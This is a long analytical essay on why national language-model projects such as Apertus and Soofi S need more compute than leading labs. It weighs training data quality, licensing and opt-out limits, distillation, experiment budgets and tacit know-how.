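*DataComp-LM* (2024) fixes a model's design, size and number of training tokens and varies only the choice of text. The text comes from a pool of 240 trillion tokens collected by Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 280 billion tokens of the best selection, DCLM-Baseline, beat Meta's Llama 2 7B by five points on MMLU with a seventh of the compute. A longer training run scored 64%, two points below Llama 3 8B, which used 6.6 times as much compute.

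Some of the gain came from better text extraction. Common Crawl supplies a version of each page with the text already extracted, and most open datasets had used it. Extracting the text again with better tools raised the average score on 22 tests by at least 2.5 points. Another gain came from a small classifier that kept only the best tenth of the pages. The average was 35.7 when the classifier was trained with Wikipedia articles as its examples of good text, and 41.0 when the examples were answers to instructions and popular posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations.

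*open-sci-ref-0.02* (Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues, 2025) similarly compared nine datasets. Every model in the table has 1.7 billion parameters and the same training recipe, so models trained on the same number of tokens used the same compute. The last column is calculated here from the paper's rounded scores.

| Training text | Tokens | Average of 11 tests | MMLU | CommonsenseQA | Average of the other nine |
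|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-CC-HQ | 1tn | 67% | 52% | 60% | 69.1% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 1tn | 64% | 40% | 47% | 68.1% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1tn | 60% | 32% | 23% | 67.1% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.3tn | 57% | 26% | 21% | 64.0% |
| MixtureVitae | 0.3tn | 56% | 39% | 49% | 58.7% |
| Comma | 0.3tn | 50% | 27% | 21% | 55.9% |
| Common Corpus (English) | 0.3tn | 47% | 25% | 19% | 52.6% |

At a trillion training tokens, switching from FineWeb-Edu, a popular selection of educational web pages, to Nvidia's Nemotron-CC-HQ raises MMLU from 32% to 52%. With the slope of 0.789, that is a compute-equivalent gap of about 140-fold, larger than the 90-fold gap between Soofi S and Apertus. Even the steepest slope used earlier gives a 36-fold gap. But the same people trained the FineWeb-Edu and Nemotron-CC-HQ models with the same recipe and compute, and the only difference was which dataset they downloaded.

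The figure of 140 is inflated, because the slope is for MMLU-Pro and 32% is not far above guessing. Nezhurina and colleagues also note that, in models this small, MMLU is especially sensitive to text written as instructions or reasoning, which Nemotron-CC-HQ contains. CommonsenseQA shows the same sensitivity. On the other nine tests, Nemotron-CC-HQ leads by only 2.0 points. Training on 1 trillion tokens of FineWeb-Edu instead of 0.3 trillion added 3.1 points on those nine, so on these tests switching to Nemotron-CC-HQ helps only about as much as doubling the compute.

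A gap on MMLU-Pro may therefore depend a good deal on how much question-and-answer text each team put into pretraining. The effect is not just practice at the test format, though. *DataComp-LM* found that models pretrained on text chosen to resemble instructions still benefit from later instruction tuning.

The ranking holds in larger models. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) cites Nvidia's tests of 8-billion-parameter models trained on a trillion tokens, in which Nemotron-CC averaged 60.1 on ten tests, DCLM-Baseline 57.0 and FineWeb-Edu 53.2. That spread was wider than the gain from the architecture change the paper studied. Individual data selection techniques bring smaller gains. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) reports that its method reduces compute by an average factor of 1.27 to 2.42, depending on the alternative it is compared with.

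Filtering should matter less as compute grows, because a large enough model can learn something even from poor text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) projects that unfiltered Common Crawl would eventually beat the filtered versions it tested, but in some cases only at around 10³⁰ FLOP. That is about 150,000 times the compute used to train Apertus, so national projects are well within the range where filtering helps.

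In *Scaling Laws Revisited*, Subramanyam and Chen (2025) add a data quality term to the established relation between loss, parameters and tokens. Lower quality acts like a smaller amount of text, though less than proportionally. But they created low quality by adding noise to text, and nobody has a comparable scale for real web pages, so an analyst can't look up the quality of Apertus's data and correct for it.

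One state-backed model, EuroLLM-1.7B, appears alongside the controlled runs. It averages 52% on the 11 tests, five points below the shorter FineWeb-Edu run, despite using 13 times as much compute. Because it was also trained on many other languages and differs in design, Nezhurina and colleagues rightly decline to attribute the shortfall to data quality.

### How much of software progress is data

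Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most of what analysts call algorithmic progress comes from better data. Alibaba's Qwen3 has nearly the same architecture and training setup as Llama 2 but performs far better, and Millidge attributes almost all of the difference to its training text. Developers used to train on lightly filtered web pages. They now pay experts to write questions and answers, and use large amounts of synthetic text aimed at the skills that benchmarks test. Millidge compares the resulting models to a child drilled for one exam, but admits offering no detailed evidence for the argument.

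In a review for Epoch AI, Ho finds the argument partly convincing and considers synthetic data and distillation its strongest part. Ho adds that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain. It is less clear that the numbers support the argument, because some studies that tried to leave out distilled models and synthetic data still found very fast progress.

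Millidge proposed settling the question by training old and new recipes on old and new data with the same compute. Patel and Han later ran a small version of this experiment. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, moving from 2019 data to 2025 data improved efficiency 12-fold, while moving from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe improved it 3.7-fold. They describe the two effects as mostly independent. If the effects were fully independent, the combined gain would be about 44-fold, but their joint figure of 1.57-fold a year compounds to only 15-fold over the six years. The gains therefore overlap, and there is no unique way to divide the total between data and recipe.

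The data share may also be smaller for models the size of Apertus. Patel and Han suggest that small models need carefully chosen text because they have little capacity to spare, whereas better recipes were mainly valuable for making very large runs possible. Either way, any yearly rate used to adjust for release date already includes improvements in public data, so an analyst who also adjusts for better datasets will count part of the gain twice.

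### Opt-outs and licences

A team may also have worse text because it follows stricter rules. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers not to copy their pages. Common Crawl respects the file when it visits, but pages it copied before the owner objected remain in the archive and in datasets built from it. The Apertus team removed those older copies too, and so lost a larger share of its English text than of its text in other languages. It used only permissively licensed code. It also left 2% of tokens out of the loss calculation to make the model less likely to memorise passages word for word.

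The opt-outs seem to have had little effect on model performance. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) trained one 1.5-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu and another on the same collection without the sites that had opted out by January 2025. The filter removed 8% of the tokens. The filtered model averaged 42.8% on ten general tests and the unfiltered one 42.5%. When the team also removed 1,158 news publishers, a further 4% of the text, the average was 42.6%. The team thinks one reason for the small effect is that other sites republish much of what the large publishers write.

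This evidence is weaker than it looks. Both models scored about 20% on CommonsenseQA, which is what guessing would score with five options, so that test could not have detected a loss. The filtered model's small lead comes entirely from WinoGrande, where the unfiltered model was also close to guessing. Without WinoGrande, the unfiltered model is ahead by 0.3 points. Fan and colleagues say they don't know whether the result holds for larger models. They also work at the two Swiss universities that developed Apertus.

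They did find a loss in medicine. They took a model trained only on permitted text and added back the medical sites for the last stretch of training. With 100 billion training tokens in all, adding the sites made no consistent difference. With 1.7 trillion, it raised the score on PubMedQA, a test based on biomedical papers, from 61.4% to 63.0%, and the score on a second test, of health and science facts, from 44.5% to 46.9%. The loss may therefore grow with longer training, and Apertus was trained on 15 trillion tokens. But losses of about two points in one field are far too small to explain a 26-fold gap.

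Permissive licensing is also a poor explanation for Apertus's score of 30% on HumanEval, against 74% for Soofi S. According to Droste and colleagues, the repository code in Soofi S's training data was permissively licensed too. Soofi S was also trained on code from ordinary web pages and large amounts of model-written code exercises, which probably matter more.

Training only on openly licensed text is a much tighter restriction. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text, including government documents, open-access papers, old books and code. The developers trained Comma, a 7-billion-parameter model, on a trillion tokens of this text. Comma beat models of the same size and token count on more than half of the tests. It was strong on academic knowledge and code but weak on everyday common sense, perhaps because few blogs and hobby sites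 carry an open licence.

The rivals in that comparison were models such as Meta's first LLaMA and MPT-7B, both from 2023, whose developers had worse web data than anyone can download now. The Comma text does less well against a current dataset, FineWeb-Edu. In the controlled runs in the table, models trained on the Comma text average 50%, compared with 57% for those trained on FineWeb-Edu. If scores on the Comma text rose with more training as they did on FineWeb-Edu, closing that gap would take about 10 times as much compute, or about 23 times on the nine tests in the last column. None of the 11 tests covers code, where Comma does best. The extra compute needed to make up for legal limits on data therefore ranges from almost none for respecting opt-outs to ten times as much or more for using only openly licensed text.

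Outside English, the supply of text is also a problem. *The German Commons* (2025) collects 154 billion tokens of openly licensed German text. Soofi S was trained on about 2.4 trillion tokens of German, so its developers would have had to repeat the whole collection around 16 times to rely on it alone. Instead they used web text, translations and a commercial licence for Genios, an archive of 193 million German newspaper and trade-press articles. Developers can evidently pay to get around some legal limits. Genios made up 1.3% of the text in the first training phase and is the only source the team can't publish.

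The projects that disclose the most training data also face the most legal restrictions. *The German Commons* notes that republishing web text in a dataset without its owners' consent infringes copyright. A company that keeps its training data private does not republish anything.

*MixtureVitae* (2025) gets around the limits another way, by combining permissively licensed and other low-risk text with synthetic exercises from models whose licences allow such use. In the table it comes within a point of FineWeb-Edu, but nearly all of its recovery is on MMLU and CommonsenseQA. On the other nine tests it is still five points behind. The synthetic text made up for part of what was lost to legal restrictions on data, but this gain is partly due to the models that wrote it.

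### Compute that stays with the teacher

Distillation can transfer ability with very little compute. In 2025, DeepSeek used answers from its reasoning model R1 to train several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, training on that many tokens takes about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and generating them takes about 3 × 10²⁰. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, some 5,000 times as much as the Qwen model's extra training, and the Qwen model's compute count includes none of R1's.

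The apparent compute saving from distillation depends on the test. On GPQA Diamond, the distilled models matched others pretrained with several times as much compute, and on MATH they matched models pretrained with hundreds of times as much or more. A student's size also limits its performance. On GPQA Diamond, the teacher, R1, scored 71.5%, the 32-billion-parameter student 62.1%, and the smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, 33.8%. On MATH, even the smallest scored 83.9%, against R1's 97.3%.

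For a broader set of abilities, Epoch AI relies on rougher evidence. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the tokens. Its training included other improvements besides distillation, so distillation accounts for at most a sixfold saving in tokens. Epoch AI judges that distillation narrows a compute gap several-fold but probably doesn't close a tenfold one. It adds that distilled models may do better on popular benchmarks than in general use, and that good reasoning models still need large-scale reinforcement learning of their own.

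A several-fold saving is small next to the gaps for Apertus and ALIA, but it is as large as most of the date-adjusted gaps for the Emirati and Indian models, which lay between 1 and about 5. Using a strong teacher could create or hide a gap of that size. The rival models may have had teachers too. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, and Epoch AI says MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens that way. When an analyst compares a national model with a Chinese open-weight one, both compute counts may therefore be incomplete.

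How to complete the count is debatable. The narrow approach adds only the compute used to produce the text. *DataOrchestra* (2026) does this for its own data pipeline, adding up the operations of every model that reads, judges or rewrites a document. The broad approach also adds the compute used to train the teacher, and so measures what the project would have needed if no teacher had existed. But adding all of R1's training compute to the total for each of a hundred students would count the same training run a hundred times.

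### Whose data is in Soofi S

Among state-backed models, this matters most for Soofi S, because it is the most efficient and best documented of the European ones. Droste and colleagues list the sources of the text pool for its first training phase, and datasets published by Nvidia add up to about 82% of it. Much of that is ordinary web text that Nvidia had sorted by quality. The rest is synthetic, including rephrased web pages, questions and answers based on them, mathematics problems, encyclopedia-style articles, and reviews and translations of computer code.

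Instruction and reasoning text made up 14% of the training mixture in the first phase and 20% in the second. Instruction data alone made up about 73% of the pool for the short final phase, which used long documents. Droste and colleagues say that training on such text early improves the base model's step-by-step reasoning. This presumably also helped Soofi S in their tests, which compared only base models.

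Nvidia also used other companies' models, rephrasing web pages with a 12-billion-parameter model from Mistral and later with one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Some of the German model's efficiency therefore comes from France and China, through Nvidia's data. Producing the text took fairly little compute. A 12-billion-parameter model needs about 5 × 10²² FLOP to read a trillion tokens and write another trillion, a tenth of the compute used to train Soofi S itself. The compute used to train the teacher models and to run Nvidia's experiments with different prompts and filters is harder to estimate.

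German institutions and open research projects supplied much of the translated German text, including a German version of ClimbMix, an English web collection. The team also decided how often to repeat each source. It used the best web pages two to six times, left out those of middling quality, and repeated its best German web source more than eight times in the first phase.

Nvidia's datasets are free to download, so access to them doesn't distinguish the Soofi S team from other national projects. Money doesn't either, apart from the cost of the Genios licence. The team's advantage was the judgement to build on the strongest public data and adjust it for German. This takes real skill, but a different skill from making such data from scratch, and the project would be vulnerable if Nvidia stopped publishing its datasets.

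### Whether data work counts as know-how

Choosing training text is in some ways a craft. *DataComp-LM* found that human ratings of quality were of little use for picking good text. It also tested the common advice to mix in Wikipedia, books and academic papers. Doing so raised the average score for a weakly filtered dataset by 2.2 points but lowered it for DCLM-Baseline by 1.2, so someone who knew only the common advice would have made the best dataset worse.

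State-backed teams can build good datasets. *DataComp-LM* first tested four existing datasets and found that the best was RefinedWeb, which the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi had built for its Falcon models.

On the other hand, much of this knowledge has turned out to be easy to write down. The better text extraction, like the short leads in the TEA laser, was easy to copy once somebody pointed it out. Testing datasets also takes little compute. The smallest *DataComp-LM* experiment takes 26 hours on one H100 chip, and dataset rankings at that size correlated at 0.84 with those from runs that used nearly 300 times as much compute.

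Small and large tests don't always agree, however. MixtureVitae ranked near the bottom in models with 130 million parameters but was close to FineWeb-Edu at 1.7 billion. A team that had tested only the small models would have rejected it. Knowing when to distrust a small test is probably the most tacit part of the work, although a team with a large budget can replace some of that judgement with bigger tests.

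Removing every effect of data from the comparison would therefore remove some of the know-how too. The Apertus team would still get credit for a recipe that beat OLMo 2's, but the Soofi S team would get little, because it took its architecture unchanged from Nvidia and most of the decisions it made itself were about text. A fairer rule is to adjust only for text that a team could not have used because the law forbade it, the licence cost too much or the teacher model was closed to the team. If a team overlooked a good public dataset or mixed its sources badly, that should still count against it.

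Two small experiments would help to separate the causes. One is to run the national team's recipe on another developer's data, as Apertus's developers have already done with Ai2's. The other is to train a standard model on the national team's own text and compare it with the public baselines from Nezhurina and colleagues. At 1.7 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, that training takes about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 0.05% of the compute used for Apertus.

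## Whether the remaining gap measures tacit know-how

Suppose an analyst has allowed for release date, language, data and distillation, and a national team still needs five times as much compute as a leading lab for the same score. That factor of five is a residual, meaning whatever the known causes leave unexplained. The analyst can't conclude from it that missing tacit know-how is the cause, because no step in the calculation measured know-how.

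Economists have the same problem with productivity. In 1956 Moses Abramovitz found that growth in labour and capital explained very little of the rise in American output per person since the 1870s. He called the remainder "some sort of measure of our ignorance", though many economists later called it technical progress.

The compute residual is just as mixed. A leading lab may have a codified secret, such as a one-page data mixture that any competent rival could use the day it leaked. It may have run hundreds of tests that the national team had no budget for, or had a looser deadline. It may have been lucky, since models from a single developer differ widely in efficiency. Errors in the scores and compute figures also end up in the residual. Tacit skill presumably contributes too, but the size of the residual doesn't show how much. A team with excellent judgement and almost no budget for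 tests might match the efficiency of a mediocre team that tested everything, and the residual would show no gap despite a real difference in skill.

Two comparisons involving national models hold some of these causes constant.

### Apertus on OLMo 2's data

For the replay in which the Swiss recipe needed fewer tokens than OLMo 2's, Hernández-Cano and colleagues saved the exact sequence of tokens from Ai2's software and matched the network's width and depth, the batch size and the learning-rate schedule. The main differences were the optimiser, the loss calculation, the placement of the normalisation steps and the activation function (a simple formula that each layer applies to its numbers).

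The conditions slightly favored Ai2. Its settings suited its own 7-billion-parameter model but caused several loss spikes early in the Apertus version's training. The Apertus models also had a larger vocabulary, which makes the next token harder to predict.

The replay isolates network design and optimisation, in small models at the start of training. It is evidence that the Swiss team can design an efficient recipe. It is less clear that the advantage would have lasted, because even the longer replay covered only 80 billion tokens, about 0.5% of what Apertus was later trained on. The advantage also shrank with model size, from a factor of about 1.9 at 1 billion parameters to 1.4 at 7 billion. If it kept shrinking at that rate, it would be only about 1.05 at 70 billion, though this extrapolation uses just two points, one of them affected by the loss spikes. Even with an advantage that small,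 the Swiss recipe would be level with OLMo 2's, so most of the 26-fold gap between Apertus 70B and Olmo 3 must have come from something the replay didn't test, such as the training text, the later stages of training or the settings for the large run.

Most of the advantage in the replay also came from codified knowledge. In separate tests with 1.5-billion-parameter models, an optimiser called AdEMAMix lowered the loss from 2.037 to 2.002 and an activation function called xIELU lowered it to 1.997, while the other changes had almost no effect. Members of the Apertus project had helped develop both and published papers on them. Ai2 can adopt either by reading the papers, so a 1.4- to 1.9-fold difference in efficiency between two capable teams needn't involve much tacit skill.

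### A learning rate that was probably too low

Something seems to have gone wrong in training the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model. The team kept the learning rate high for most of the run and lowered it in a final cooldown, when the loss normally falls faster and benchmark scores jump. The 8-billion-parameter model improved in this way, but the larger one did not. Hernández-Cano and colleagues suspect that the larger model's peak learning rate (1.0 × 10⁻⁵, an eleventh of the smaller model's) was too low and that the model was still learning from the earlier data mixture when the cooldown began. They write that a tight schedule kept them from working out how the rate should change with model size, or from trying more values at scale.

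A year later, *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), the report on the next version, supported this suspicion. The team continued training the 70B model from a checkpoint before the cooldown, using unchanged data and several peak learning rates. Twice the original rate did best. The results were reliable within tens of billions of tokens. Training on fifty billion tokens would take about 2.1 × 10²² FLOP, or 0.3% of the original run.

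The mistake could reflect a lack of skill, a shortage of time, or a shortage of experiments anywhere in the world. The test needed so little compute that the team could have run it at almost any point in the original training, and more experienced engineers might have thought of it or distrusted the number in the first place. But the team knew that it should test the learning rate and had a deadline to meet. Nobody had used AdEMAMix on a language model this large, either, so there was no published value to copy and nobody with experience to ask. An outsider who had only the benchmark scores couldn't distinguish these explanations, since each would produce a 70B model that scored poorly for its compute.

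More tests would not have removed the need for judgement. When the team began training the new 8B model, doubling its learning rate had also looked better in small experiments, but the result did not carry over to the real run. Xu and colleagues discarded that run and went back to the old rate. The software had also missed the high-quality English web pages, the mathematics and the code in that run, because the training text was spread across team members' personal directories with no single list of it. The loss on text eventually recovered but the benchmark scores did not. Any team can avoid missing text by keeping a list, but it is harder to write down when to trust a small experiment.

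It is unknown how much the low learning rate hurt the original Apertus. The new version was also trained on new text, images and sound, so its better scores can't be credited to the new rate alone. Even within version 1.5, the effects of skill and resources are hard to separate. The 70B model does little better than the 8B model on images and sound, and Xu and colleagues give two likely reasons: it inherited the low learning rate, and the project ended its training early to use the chips for its next model.

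### Soofi S and a published recipe

The Soofi S team kept Nvidia's design for Nemotron 3 Nano and changed the training text, which is roughly the opposite of what the Apertus team did. Droste and colleagues chose a shared architecture partly to measure the effect of their text on its own.

The comparison does this fairly well, but the results vary widely between tests. Soofi S leads by an average of 0.6 points in English and 4.6 in German. It is 15 points ahead on competition mathematics in English and on a test of German proficiency, but 7 points behind on LBPP, the harder coding test. Some of its lead could also come from the paraphrased benchmark questions in its training text. On the English MMLU-Pro, the measure used for most of the gaps so far, the two models are almost tied at 51.4% and 51.6%. Nvidia reported about 25 trillion training tokens, compared with 26.7 trillion for Soofi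 S, so the compute-equivalent gap is about 1.1. Adjusting for the seven months between the models would raise it to about 2.2.

A national team came close to matching an experienced American developer, but whether that shows skill depends on the kind of skill being measured. Nvidia's researchers had already chosen the design and tested it at full size. Droste and colleagues also trained the model with Nvidia's software instead of their own, because it already supported the new architecture reliably. They did not have to guess, as the Swiss team did, how an untried optimiser would behave at scale. Following a published recipe made experience less necessary for this part of the work.

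Even with the recipe, the team had to choose and weigh the German text and keep up to 512 chips running for seven weeks in a computing centre that had opened only the month before. The loss never diverged. Written instructions had not been enough for Collins's laser builders. Perhaps training a language model is easier to learn from documents than building a laser was, because so much of the method can be shared as working code. But Deutsche Telekom had built the computing centre with Nvidia, and if Nvidia's engineers also advised the German team, the case would be more like that of the lasers.

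The compute efficiency of Soofi S reflects Nvidia's design work as well as the team's own. The Apertus team scores lower for having tried new methods on its main run, even though that run taught the team, and anyone who reads its reports, something about how those methods behave at 70 billion parameters. Part of the gap between the two models therefore comes from the extra compute needed to develop a training recipe instead of copying one.

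### Who can afford to experiment

Leading labs can replace a lot of judgement with testing. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated how three companies divided their compute budgets for research and development. They took the totals for the two Chinese companies from stock-market filings and estimated the cost of the runs that produced released models. The last column is calculated from their percentages.

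| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs | Other R&D compute for each $1 of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |

The rest of the spending went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. These shares measure spending, not FLOP, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs.

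The Apertus 70B run took around 6 million chip-hours. At Z.ai's ratio, a project of that size would use another 43 million for everything besides the main run. That would take five and a half months on all 10,752 GH200 chips in Alps, the Swiss supercomputer that *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes. The main design tests in the Apertus report, including the OLMo 2 replay, add up to only roughly 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, or 0.2% of the main run. The team certainly ran other tests, but they are unlikely to make up much of the difference.

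Counting only the final run can therefore make a lab look more efficient when it has instead moved compute into experiments. GPT-5 is probably an example. Its final run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks its development probably took more compute in total, since OpenAI's R&D compute spending was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

In theory, followers should need fewer experiments because they can copy what worked for the leaders. Denain and Wu looked for this in their figures and found no clear pattern. MiniMax spends a larger share on final runs than OpenAI, as the theory predicts, but Z.ai spends about the same share as OpenAI. Without its video models, MiniMax's share would fall to about 12%. The data cover only three companies and have wide margins of error, so they can't show whether the theory is right.

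Inventing a method can take little compute. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, traced 36 innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 to the papers that introduced them and added up the compute for each paper's experiments. About half used no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and about half needed no more hardware than eight H100 chips. The experiments for the original Transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a hundred-thousandth of what Apertus took. Nine of the 36 needed almost no FLOP, though some of those needed many chips at once, for example to test ways of dividing a model among them.

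A small budget may still explain poor efficiency, because Barnett counted only the published experiments, which leaves out failed ideas and most of the later work of checking that an idea still helps in a large model. The Apertus team had no trouble inventing methods but lacked the chance to tune them at 70 billion parameters. Invention is also taking more compute. Among innovations that needed a meaningful amount, the requirement grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the typical one will need about 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, more than Soofi S took to train.

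Experiments and tacit skill are also hard to separate in principle, because people acquire the skill by running experiments. An engineer who has watched a hundred large runs probably has a better sense of which learning rates look wrong than one who has watched two. A national team may lack some of this know-how because its budget was too small for its staff to run the experiments that would have taught them.

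### Do the leading labs have a large secret advantage?

The best-known argument that the remaining gap doesn't measure tacit know-how is based on Meta's Llama 3 405B. In July 2024 Meta published a long paper on the model, an ordinary dense Transformer, giving its size, token count, learning rate and a record of the hardware failures during training. Meta reported a score of 73.3% on MMLU-Pro, against 74.0% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. According to this argument, if a documented design could come that close to the best closed models of the day, secrets can't have been necessary to reach roughly their level of performance.

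But this argument compares scores, not efficiency. Training Llama 3 405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and OpenAI has never said how much GPT-4o took. If Meta used extra compute to make up for inefficient methods, as Shah says many people believe, OpenAI could have been several times more efficient despite the similar scores. Meta's staff were also highly experienced, so the model doesn't show what a newcomer could do with the paper.

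The speed of copying is better evidence against a large and lasting advantage. In its essay on compute-poor labs, Epoch AI points out that several developers produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, sometimes with several times less training compute. A small academic team also came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months and with little public information. Outsiders could not have done this so quickly if the methods had depended mainly on skills that only the original teams had.

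Mertens and colleagues, however, estimated large differences between developers even after allowing for compute and date. If methods spread within months, a developer that stays ahead for years must have something that spreads more slowly, and tacit skill is an obvious candidate. Epoch AI estimates that two of the leading labs, OpenAI and Anthropic, pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after allowing for the cost of living.

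But a lab that could afford more experiments than its rivals could also stay ahead with a steady supply of new secrets, even if each lasted only a few months. From outside, this would look just like a lasting difference in skill. The estimates by Mertens and colleagues also don't show whether any lead lasted.

The gap that remains after a developer publishes its methods is better evidence of tacit skill, because publication should remove any advantage based on codified secrets. Nvidia published unusually full details of Nemotron 3 Nano, along with much of the data, and a German team nearly matched its efficiency within months. One case is weak evidence, but it suggests that tacit skill accounts for only a small part of the gap between national teams and the best-documented developers. OpenAI and Anthropic can't be tested this way because neither has published a full recipe for a recent leading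 model.

### Better tests

The most direct test would be to give several teams the same text, chips, compute and deadline, and score their models on questions none of them had seen. Each team would train several models to reduce the effect of luck. Some teams would get only a written recipe, and others would also have an adviser who had trained large models. The difference in scores between the two groups would show how much personal contact adds to written instructions.

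This need not take much compute. At the utilisation the Soofi S team achieved, a run of 10²² FLOP takes about 5,000 hours on one B200 chip. Ten teams could each train five models in about as many chip-hours as Soofi S alone took. But runs this small don't test the skills that only larger runs require. The problem with the Apertus learning rate did not show up even in the 8B model, which took about 70 times as much compute as one of these runs.

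Comparing successive models from one team would show whether it was learning faster than the field. Apertus 1.5 is a poor test because its developers continued training the models from the first version, so most of the compute in them dates from that version. The next Apertus would be a better test if the team trains it from scratch. Soofi S followed Teuken 7B, an earlier German model from some of the same researchers, but much of the improvement came from Nvidia's recipe. To separate learning from borrowing, a team could train small models with its old and new recipes on the same text, and list the changes it took from published work.

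Such a comparison also needs to track who did the work. Of the 17 people in the core team for the first Apertus, only six are in the core team for version 1.5, and two more are listed as contributors. The three project leads are the same. Some of the others may be working on the next model, but turnover like this is normal in universities, where doctoral students do much of the work. If the skill is tacit, people who leave take it with them unless they have trained their successors.

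Another test is to compare a team's efficiency before and after it hires people who have trained large models, using similar teams without such hires as a control. But new staff often arrive with new funding, and they may bring secrets as well as skill. Hires from developers that already publish nearly everything, such as Ai2, would be the most informative because they would have few secrets to bring. Any improvement would then more likely reflect skill that the publications did not convey.

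Performance per FLOP leaves out hardware utilisation, which is a sign of a different skill. Coles and colleagues describe months of work to make Alps fit for training Apertus. Among other problems, a flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, kept crashing machines during long jobs. Someone had reported and fixed the flaw in 2022, but the newest version approved for the system still contained it. Although this knowledge was codified and public, people still had to work out that the flaw was causing the crashes. Engineers from Nvidia and from HPE, which built the machine, helped to solve such problems, and some of the solutions are now in standard software that other centres can install. The Swiss centre is also building tools that show less experienced users whether their programs are using the chips inefficiently. Some of this work will therefore soon require less skill.

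Failed runs are harder to interpret. A developer with many failures may be careless or may be trying harder things, and developers choose which failures to report. A very smooth run isn't always a good sign either. Hernández-Cano and colleagues were surprised that Apertus 70B trained on 15 trillion tokens without a major loss spike, but low learning rates tend to make training stable. The low learning rate probably limited the model's performance, and it may also have prevented loss spikes.
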